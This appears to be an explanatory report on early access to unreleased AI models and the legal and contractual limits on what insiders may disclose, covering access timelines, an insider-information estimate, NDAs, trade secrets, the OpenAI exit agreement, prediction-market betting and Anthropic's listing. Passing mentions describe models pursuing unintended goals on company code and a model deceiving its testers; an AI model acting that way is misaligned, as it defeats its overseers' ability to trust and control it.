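# Early access to unreleased AI models and what those who have it may say

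## Who uses AI models before release and how much more they know

Companies that build large AI models usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before any public release. Staff test it, write software with it and run research on it, and the company also gives access to a few outsiders, such as safety testers, government institutes and business partners. Some models are never released more widely. Early access is permission to use a model before the public can. People who have it know things that investors, rival companies, regulators and independent researchers would like to know, but contracts, company policy and the law limit what people with early access may say.

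An unreleased model is one that a company uses internally but the public cannot get. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Definitions vary slightly. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the subject, limits the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines "internal use" more broadly, to include publicly available models when staff run them with greater capabilities, wider permissions or weaker safety filters than customers get.

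### From training to release

A model starts with pretraining, in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant, partly through worked examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout training, and one name can refer to many of them.

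The clearest recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its developer, Anthropic, described it in a system card, a document reporting a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes the final snapshot, used for most of the reported tests, from earlier snapshots and from a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Unlike customers, staff who worked with the "helpful only" version could learn how the model behaves without safeguards.

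Internal deployment comes next. Before Anthropic let its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had argued for checks at this stage in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. Thieves can steal a model before its release, staff can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended while it works on the company's code.

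Outside testing often overlaps with internal use. An outside tester is anyone not on the developer's payroll who gets early access to evaluate, attack or review a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several such groups, including government bodies, to test it for risks of cyber attack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Testers do not always get the model that is released. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, first examined an early version of Mythos Preview that was substantially less capable than the final one, according to the essay *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. The public version of OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did worse than the internal version on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. The drop reportedly occurred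 because adapting the model for chat removed some of its ability. An accurate description of a pre-release version can therefore mislead people about the released model.

Companies no longer release models all at once. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 without putting the model on general sale, the first time it had done so. Two months later it released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, then began adding a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November.

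### The people with access

Employees are the first to use a new model, but access ranges from the whole company to a few teams or executives, according to Apollo Research. Where access is wide, staff informally learn a good deal about the model's manner, its habits, and how it fails during real work. Anthropic added a section to the Mythos Preview card that consists mostly of striking outputs its staff came across in weeks of testing.

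Companies also limit what staff know about one another's projects, so an engineer may use a new model every day but know little about how a different team trained it or what that team is training next. Buck Shlegeris drafted *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) for the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Anders edited it. In it, Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, which still leaves a fair amount that the employee does not know.

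Executives see across those divisions and can consider the test results alongside the release plan and the accounts. Board directors depend mostly on what executives give them, and a director may know the arguments over a release in detail without ever having used the model.

Outside testers work closely with one model for a short time and see little of the company's other projects. METR, for example, had GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it. Paid workers also get early access. Anthropic recruits them through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models.

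Governments get access through their testing institutes. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for national security risks before deployment, under voluntary arrangements. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, wanted to extend these arrangements to earlier stages of development. Officials have since learned who can use a model as well as how it performed in tests. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* portrays the US Commerce Department as deciding who could use the strongest model then available, while it fought the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

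Selected customers are a newer group with early access. *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* (Big Technology) reported that Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic's terms restrict them to cybersecurity work. Google and Microsoft also build their own AI models, so early access can reach a direct rival. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder) reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had what it called "early, unbounded access" to Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7. A customer like that can compare two developers' models before release, which staff at either developer would find hard to do.

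Reviewers usually get the most limited view of an unreleased model. Anthropic asked Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist to assess Mythos Preview for its section on the model's welfare. Journalists and product reviewers tend to get access last, often days before a launch and under an embargo, which is an agreement not to publish until a set time.

### How long the head start has lasted

Older cases still shape people's expectations. Shlegeris estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues count roughly six months of internal use and safety testing. The figures are compatible because they start from different points.

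For o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, insiders' lead is usually put at about ten months, from the first reports of a project named "Q*" in November 2023 to o1's release in September 2024. Shlegeris writes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for that time. This slightly overstates the secrecy, because Q* was an earlier breakthrough on which OpenAI built o1, and its name was in the press from the start. Insiders had the results, while outsiders had only a rumour that Q* could solve unfamiliar mathematics problems.

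By 2025 the interval before release seemed to have shrunk. Delaney and colleagues cite the three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5 as a sign of this, but add that OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer. The three weeks are the length of METR's access, so they are only a minimum for internal use. In the month GPT-5 launched, Delaney and Acharya pointed to another OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition and would not be public for months. They also mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data for its own engineers, which has no release date from which to measure an interval.

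Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks later. The people who trained the model knew about it before 24 February, so they knew at least six weeks before the announcement. The public found out sooner than Anthropic intended. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), a default setting in the company's content management system had left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, and after Fortune reported on them, Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with select customers.

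Outsiders learned that the model existed after about a month and saw its test results after six weeks. (Shlegeris, in a footnote, puts the results at one month, but the dates on the card do not support that.) When Anthropic announced the model, it did not plan to make it generally available. The public got the news of GPT-4, its scores and the model itself on the same day, so a single figure for "the gap" made more sense then than it does now.

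### An estimate of two and a half months

In his essay, Shlegeris tries to measure the value of inside information by comparing two imagined offers. One is a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know *n* months from now. The other is a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information an employee would normally get. His measure is the value of *n* at which he would be indifferent between the two.

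His answer is 2.5 months. He counts only information that would help him make AI turn out well, not the other advantages of the job, such as using the newest models to speed up research. He says he is not very sure of the figure and would like someone to run a proper survey. He also asked company staff, and their median answer was similar, though he does not say how many he asked.

The figure also depends on the person. Shlegeris talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time and hears the industry's rumours, so his crystal ball shows him future rumours as well as future publications. A reader who only follows the news knows less to begin with, so *n* would probably be larger for them.

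He divides what insiders know into three categories, from most to least important: safety practice, model capabilities, and algorithms and architecture.

He includes under safety practice how companies train models to behave, which problems keep coming up, how staff fix them and how companies prevent misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks outsiders know very little about what companies do in this area. He also includes how people inside react to evidence of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not want) and whether they are likely to decide well under pressure. This is hard to judge from outside, though it is not strictly secret.

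He puts capabilities second because he thinks staff no longer learn about them much sooner than everyone else. Competition pushes companies to release a model soon after they finish training and evaluating it. Insiders also misjudge capabilities. ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's v3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

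He puts algorithms last, though a few secrets did matter. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning on a model's written chain of reasoning. He thinks it also learned early that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. But he considers most technical secrets irrelevant to safety, and he doubts that the companies have many, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind.

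Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has figures on that last point. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap of 8 points on its capability index, or about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. These figures support Shlegeris fairly well, with two reservations. Epoch could only include closed models it was able to score, so the figures don't measure how far open models trail those still inside a company. And many open-weight developers probably train on the outputs of closed models, as Shlegeris concedes, which makes their methods look closer to the frontier than they are.

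Two other considerations lower his number. An employee learns only one employer's secrets, and the interesting ones may be at a competitor. Staff who want him to be well informed also already tell him much that is neither widely known nor commercially important, so a job would mostly add sensitive information.

### What others made of the estimate

Some company staff whom Shlegeris knows had moderately revised their views on the risk of misalignment after learning how their employer trained its models and dealt with problems. Others said this private information had not changed their views much.

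In reply to the essay, one commenter objected that considering only passive knowledge understates the benefit of being an employee, who can also run experiments or question the people who ran them. Another thought that employment could make some things harder to see, because staff who are sure that they hold the secret to some capability may ignore outside work on it, much as established firms have often dismissed start-ups they knew about as irrelevant.

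The strongest objection to the number is about time. One commenter wrote that people inside a company think about and work on a research direction years before the company knows it will succeed. Seeing 2.5 months into the future would reveal very little of this work. It would miss an idea that needs two more years, as well as one that the company quietly drops. Shlegeris's method values inside knowledge by how soon it would have come out anyway, so it works poorly for knowledge that never comes out.

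The same commenter could not reconcile the belief that companies have kept many trade secrets with how little open-weight models lag behind, and wondered whether copying explained more than Shlegeris allowed or whether the secrets mattered less. Someone else answered that the lag is misleading, because open-weight developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and do less to keep test questions out of their training data. Another reader asked why companies guard character training, when it seems less commercially sensitive than methods that raise capability. One reply said that character training is already fairly open, and pointed to documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. If that is right, the most valuable of the three kinds of inside knowledge is less exclusive than Shlegeris supposed.

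### The estimate in late 2026

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then possibly grow a great deal. It would grow if one company pulled ahead, for instance because its own AI systems were speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release models, so the ones it used internally would get further ahead of the ones it sold. He also expected companies to sell more finished applications, from which outsiders can learn less about the underlying model. Regulation or pressure from employees might reduce the insiders' advantage. He worried that companies would be most secretive when information mattered most.

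Later events support part of this. Soon after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and wrote in its system card that the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview, so ordinary customers were buying a model that Anthropic ranked below one it had held back. In August, Anthropic's risk report covered an unreleased system labelled "Model 2". The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. In November, people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models at both companies were far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

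The Axios sources are anonymous and would deserve some caution on their own, but OpenAI published a measurement the same week that agrees with them. Zvi reads the company's chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as showing that pretraining improved very sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased OpenAI model is some way ahead of both.

The cause matches the forecast less closely. Shlegeris had in mind a single leader with nobody close behind, but two close competitors held models back in the same year, and both gave safety as a reason. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do to operating systems and browsers. Exame reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its own safety criteria. The companies may also have had less flattering reasons. Big Technology asked in April whether talk of danger was marketing,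 or a way to hide a shortage of computing power. Delaney and Acharya argued in 2025 that a company has every reason to keep a model that speeds up research away from its competitors, and Zvi lists the same motive among the possible reasons for holding back Model 2. Outsiders cannot tell which of these motives applied, and more than one may have.

The capabilities part of the 2.5-month figure assumed that companies release models soon after finishing them. By November 2026 that assumption was no longer safe, and 2.5 months looks too low for a researcher who wants to know what the best models can do. Shlegeris had also warned that a month's lead gives insiders more information when progress is faster. But the companies have told the public more too. In 2023 nobody outside OpenAI had a score for the next model. By 2026 outsiders could read test results for models that were not for sale, so they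 had lost access to the models more than information about them. The figure is best read as one well-connected researcher's estimate for 2026 before the autumn, and how far it has moved since is a matter of judgement.

### What outsiders can measure

Dates are the easiest thing to establish, when the company gives them. Anthropic printed the first day of internal use for Mythos Preview. For most recent models, Delaney and colleagues say, the length of internal use is often unknown. Outside testing is little better documented. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published durations and found that many models had gone through outside evaluation with no disclosed length of access. (An AI model did much of that research and the author spot-checked it, so the individual entries need care.)

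Scores are harder to interpret. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of pretraining progress in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity. Take a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model did not see in training, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position *i*. Then

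log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

OpenAI gives a loss (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token (a geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

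Pachocki acknowledges the measure's limits. It matches no task that anyone cares about directly, and nobody knows how low it can go, so equal drops may not mean equal gains in ability. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, which is a serious omission. Zvi points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though reasoning models such as o1 arrived in between.

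There are also doubts about the recent part of the curve. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi thinks this unlikely but possible, given how little held-out text OpenAI used. The text was OpenAI's own codebase, so no outsider can repeat the test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other companies have given no such figures. Even if they had, differences in training data and in how text is split into tokens would make comparisons between companies unreliable. The chart is decent evidence that OpenAI's internal models have improved quickly, but it cannot show whether they are ahead of Anthropic's.

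A single Anthropic score is a weak basis for ranking models, since Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower on the researcher-substitution test. The August report also covered events only up to 15 July, so a reader who relied on it in late November had information more than four months old, well above Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months.

Outsiders cannot count the staff who use an unreleased model, and they cannot test its best checkpoint or the version without safeguards unless the developer lets them. Some laws now require companies to report on risks from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting publicly on the models themselves. Outsiders also cannot account for a model that no one has mentioned to them. By mid-March 2026, Anthropic staff had been using a model much stronger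 than Claude Opus 4.6 for about three weeks, but a careful reader of everything the company had published would have named Opus 4.6 as its strongest model.

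## What employees have agreed not to say

In March 2026, the Anthropic staff who were using Mythos Preview were not free to tell a friend about it. They were bound by several obligations at once, as are most people who work for a large AI company. What an employee may say depends first on the employment contract, which is usually the broadest restriction, and then on company policy, any extra limits on the project, trade-secret law, whatever they signed on leaving, and securities law. These other obligations can last longer than the contract, or breaking them can have worse consequences, and permission under one is not permission under the rest. Most of the rules below are American, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London, so English law is likely to govern many of its contracts.

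### The employment contract

Technology companies routinely have new staff sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. These agreements usually cover nearly everything non-public that an employee learns at work. For an unreleased model, that includes its existence, name, test scores, training methods, faults and release date. Sharing an opinion can also breach the agreement, because an employee who posts that the next model is a big improvement reveals roughly how well it performed in tests.

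Most NDAs don't cover information that became public through no fault of the employee, but this exception may not allow an employee to confirm a published guess. Among the documents that leaked before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) found a draft post about a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more intelligent than Opus. Fortune wrote that Capybara and Mythos appeared to be the same model. An Anthropic employee could presumably point to the article once it was published. But an employee who confirmed whether the two names referred to the same model would have told readers something that only insiders knew for certain.

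The confidentiality obligation normally continues after the job ends, often for as long as the information stays secret. English law restricts former employees somewhat less if they never signed a confidentiality clause. Since *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the duty courts imply after employment has covered trade secrets and similarly sensitive information, but not everything an employer would call confidential.

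A company rarely needs to sue over a breach. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without first proving anything in court. The company can also ask a court for damages or an injunction, which is an order to stop the breach.

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, The Information reported at the time. Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a document about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would need, removed what he thought was sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work, and that the concerns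 he had raised internally did not lead to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but an employee who removes the sensitive parts of a document on their own judgement takes a risk, because the employer may judge differently and dismiss them.

Companies have good reasons for wanting an NDA, since rivals would pay a great deal for a training method, and a company would tell its staff less if it could not rely on their silence. The objection is to contracts so broad that they cover everything non-public. Such a contract restricts disclosure of a serious safety failure as much as disclosure of a piece of training code, and leaves the employee to work out which exceptions apply. The law makes some exceptions that no contract can remove, including for people who report suspected violations to the authorities.

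### Company policy and limits inside the company

A communications policy sets out who speaks for the company, who answers journalists, and who must approve a talk, paper or post before it goes out. Google's published code of conduct, which also covers Google DeepMind staff, is a fairly typical example. Under the code, employees may not disclose confidential information in outside communications, including social media posts, or give the impression that they speak for Google unless authorised to do so.

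Most of these rules apply only during employment, and a breach usually leads to a warning or dismissal rather than a lawsuit. They can cover statements that the NDA does not. For example, an employee who repeats a published benchmark score has revealed nothing confidential, but may still have broken a rule about commenting on an upcoming product.

The company's best argument for the policy is accuracy, because the version an employee has used may differ from what customers get, or may never go on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2, the unreleased system in its risk report, was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But if every remark must go through the press office, the remarks that get out will be ones that suit it. American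 labour law also protects most non-managerial staff who act together to discuss pay and working conditions, so a company cannot lawfully forbid all public talk about work.

Some limits apply between colleagues. A company may restrict a project to named staff, who can then break the rules by telling anyone else at the company about it. In a 2023 podcast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he picks out the few things that really need protecting and keeps everything else as open as possible. *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that Anthropic strictly controls which staff may know certain key facts about AI progress. Amodei is unusually open with staff about the rest, giving them two long talks a month on whatever is on his mind and posting his opinions on the company's internal messaging system.

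These restrictions last as long as the project stays restricted, and an employee who breaks them can lose their access as well as their job. They reduce the number of people who could leak a secret or be targeted by a thief. They also mean that staff know less when they speak. Someone who knows only their own team's results may sincerely believe that the company has no stronger model.

### Trade-secret law

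Trade-secret law applies whether or not the employee signed anything. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, but it does not stop a rival who works out the same thing independently.

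An unreleased model's trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) and an unpublished training method easily fit this definition, because both are worth money to a competitor. A release date may also fit, at least until the release. It is less clear that the law covers a fact that is only embarrassing, such as a model having deceived its testers. A company could argue that rivals would learn from the failure, while an employee could answer that keeping it secret protects the company's reputation and not any technical advantage.

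Violating trade secret law carries much heavier penalties than breaking company policy. The secret's owner can claim its own losses and the other side's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the taking was wilful and malicious. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. Ding had copied large numbers of internal files about Google's AI computing systems while he was involved with companies in China, so his case is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who only talked about a model.

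Supporters of this law argue that companies would invest less in research if any departing employee could take the results with them. Critics object that the law is vague. An employee cannot look up whether a given fact is a trade secret, because a court decides that only if somebody sues, and the threat of a suit may be enough to keep the employee quiet.

### The OpenAI exit agreement

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced the main passage on his blog. The agreement bound former employees for life. It contained a non-disclosure provision and a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company even if they relied only on public information. Admitting that the agreement existed was also a breach.

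Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the exit agreement, or who signed and broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned through their time there. For many of them it was probably worth millions of dollars. Exit agreements more usually offer something new, such as severance pay, in return for a promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

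Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after Piper's report. He said that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He added that it should never have been in any OpenAI document and that he was genuinely embarrassed by it (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

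Vox then published a second article based on company documents. Altman had signed some that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature makes the claim that he did not know about the terms harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read or remembered them. Vox also reported that in two cases the former employee had only seven days to find a lawyer before the exit papers expired. OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's equity is weaker than it sounds, because the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out.

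OpenAI backed down on 23 May 2024, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The word probably reflects an exception OpenAI announced for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Some observers were not satisfied, because nobody outside the company could confirm that everyone had received the message, and anyone who had not was still under the old terms and could not safely have told the press.

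The release was also narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI gave up its power to punish former staff for criticism, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret. Someone who left in 2023 could now call the company careless but could not cite an unpublished test result as evidence.

Companies defend non-disparagement clauses as a way to end a dispute for good, which is reasonable when both sides have lawyers and both make the promise. OpenAI's version is much harder to defend because it was one-sided, permanent and secret. The secrecy also harmed outsiders, who until May 2024 could not tell whether former staff seldom criticised the company because they were content or because they had signed an agreement not to.

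### What the companies say about their present terms

None of the three companies routinely publishes the full contract its staff sign. Public knowledge of the terms comes from statements, policies and press reports.

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. That is still its clearest public statement on the subject. It has since published one of its confidentiality rules, which forbids staff from using confidential information for personal gain.

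Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. In October 2024 the company added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The policy allowed non-disparagement clauses in some agreements, but not clauses that would stop a person from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so an employee relying on the promise would need to check that the current version still contains it.

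Google DeepMind has published less about how its staff leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind employees in Britain had non-compete clauses of up to a year, during which the company paid them not to work for a rival. These clauses restrict where people work, not what they say, but they still delay the spread of inside knowledge. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enforces almost no non-compete clauses against employees, so companies there have to rely more on confidentiality.

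A public promise is useful evidence of what a company intends, and breaking it would be embarrassing. But the promise does not replace the document each employee signed, and staff who joined in different years may have signed different ones.

### Betting on a release date

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for misusing inside information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in a message that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades. Wired called this the first confirmed case of a large technology company dismissing someone for such misuse. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the Wired report at length.

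Suppose a contract pays one dollar if OpenAI launches a product by Friday, and it costs 30 cents because most bettors doubt it will. An employee who knows the launch will be on Thursday can buy at 30 cents and collect a dollar.

Other people may have done the same. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow a wallet (an account) without learning who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched these records for bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets were used to bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, the owner of another new wallet bet that he would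 return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from that wallet again.

These flags are suspicions, because none of the criteria identifies a wallet's owner, and one person can open several wallets. A new account may belong to an experienced bettor who wants privacy, or to someone who noticed a public sign that a launch was close. If inside information was involved, it could have come from a supplier or an employee's relative. The bet on Altman is especially weak evidence because newspapers were already reporting talks about his return at the time. The browser bets are harder to attribute to luck because so many new accounts appeared in so short a time. Some Slashdot readers treated the two stories as one and joked that the dismissed employee had risked a career for $16,000, but the report doesn't connect that person to any of the flagged wallets.

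The case illustrates the difference between disclosing confidential information and profiting from it. A researcher who tells a journalist that a model failed a safety test has broken a confidence but may have earned nothing. The researcher may also be able to argue that the public needed to know, though whether that argument works depends on the facts. A colleague who bets on the launch can't make that argument, because the bet tells nobody anything and the winnings come from the people on the other side of it.

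One Slashdot reader complained that shareholders and executives get to profit from an employee's work while the employee may not. The complaint is partly fair as a point about pay, but employees with equity do gain when the company does well, along with everyone else who holds it. A bet on secret information, by contrast, pays only because the other party doesn't know what the employee knows.

A bet can also leak the secret, because a large purchase raises the price and shows anyone watching the market that somebody has become very confident. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, said that so many new wallets making one bet "raises a real question about whether the secret is getting out". OpenAI therefore had a reason besides fairness to forbid these bets. It is less clear whether the dismissed employee broke the law. US regulators treat many of these contracts as derivatives,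 and the rules for derivatives include a ban on fraud that closely follows the one for shares, but whether the ban covers a particular bet can depend on the platform and the contract.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A company that sells shares to the public must follow rules on what it says before, during and after the sale, and some of these rules had already applied to Anthropic for months.

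The earliest of these rules limits statements around an offering. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares before it files a registration statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering, but only with a few basic facts. Anthropic (2026) cited that rule on 1 June when it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it added little beyond saying that it had not set a price or a number of shares.

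International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* explains that a company must next publish its registration statement, at least 15 days before executives start pitching to investors, and may not sell shares until the SEC declares the statement effective. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October. Between publication and the SEC's declaration, written promotion has to go through the prospectus (the main part of the statement) or other documents the rules allow. Lawyers usually advise companies to stay careful for 25 days after trading begins, while dealers may still have to give buyers the prospectus.

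If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the offering and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google's shares went on sale, and Google had to add the whole interview to its registration statement. An engineer's post about a remarkable unreleased model could create similar problems if it looked like part of the company's campaign to sell shares. In the week of Anthropic's listing, a mathematician on its staff asked Amodei about his "ability to announce" a result, according to the Associated Press, and published it the day after trading began.

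The argument for these limits is that investors should all get the same checked information, and there is some evidence that the checking works. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's filing. An early draft based revenue per employee on a "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year, while the public version used the revenue earned over the previous twelve months. The article, written by a lawyer who has taken companies public, credits the SEC's staff with such changes, but this is an inference because the SEC had not yet released its letters. The objection to the limits is that cautious lawyers go further than the rules require. Companies may keep publishing the ordinary factual information that they regularly give customers, and a company that has always published safety reports has a good argument that these qualify.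 An employee who is told that nobody may discuss safety because of the share sale should ask which rule is meant.

**Inside information.** Staff also have to consider material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that a reasonable investor would think important in deciding whether to trade. Trading shares on such information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential is illegal. Passing it to someone who trades can also be illegal if the person passing it on benefits personally, which can include the satisfaction of making a gift to a friend or relative. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $5 million, and the SEC can seek a civil penalty of up to three times the profit. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the law has clearly covered people who use their employer's confidential information to trade in another company's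 shares, so it applied to staff even before Anthropic's listing. After the listing on 19 November, anyone with a brokerage account could also use a secret about Anthropic to trade in its own shares.

Some facts about unreleased models are probably material and others are not. When an event may or may not happen, American courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. One exploratory model among many, with no planned release, may not be material, but a long delay to the next flagship model very likely would be. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', so an investor would want to know early how good the next model was.

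The prospectus gives a further reason to take internal models seriously. In Zvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, a model that no customer will ever use could still be material because of what it does for Anthropic's own research. Model 2 may be an example, since Axios reported that staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding and other work. Anthropic has told the public that the model exists and why it has no plan to release it, but its statement to Axios did not cover what individual employees may say. Nor does the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which deals with the shares and who controls the company. A prospectus is written for investors, so contracts and company policy are better places for staff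 to look for their own duties.

**Planned share sales.** Anthropic handles the risk by making most employees schedule their later share sales in advance. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many employees. Most large technology companies instead forbid staff to trade during certain periods and leave them fairly free at other times.

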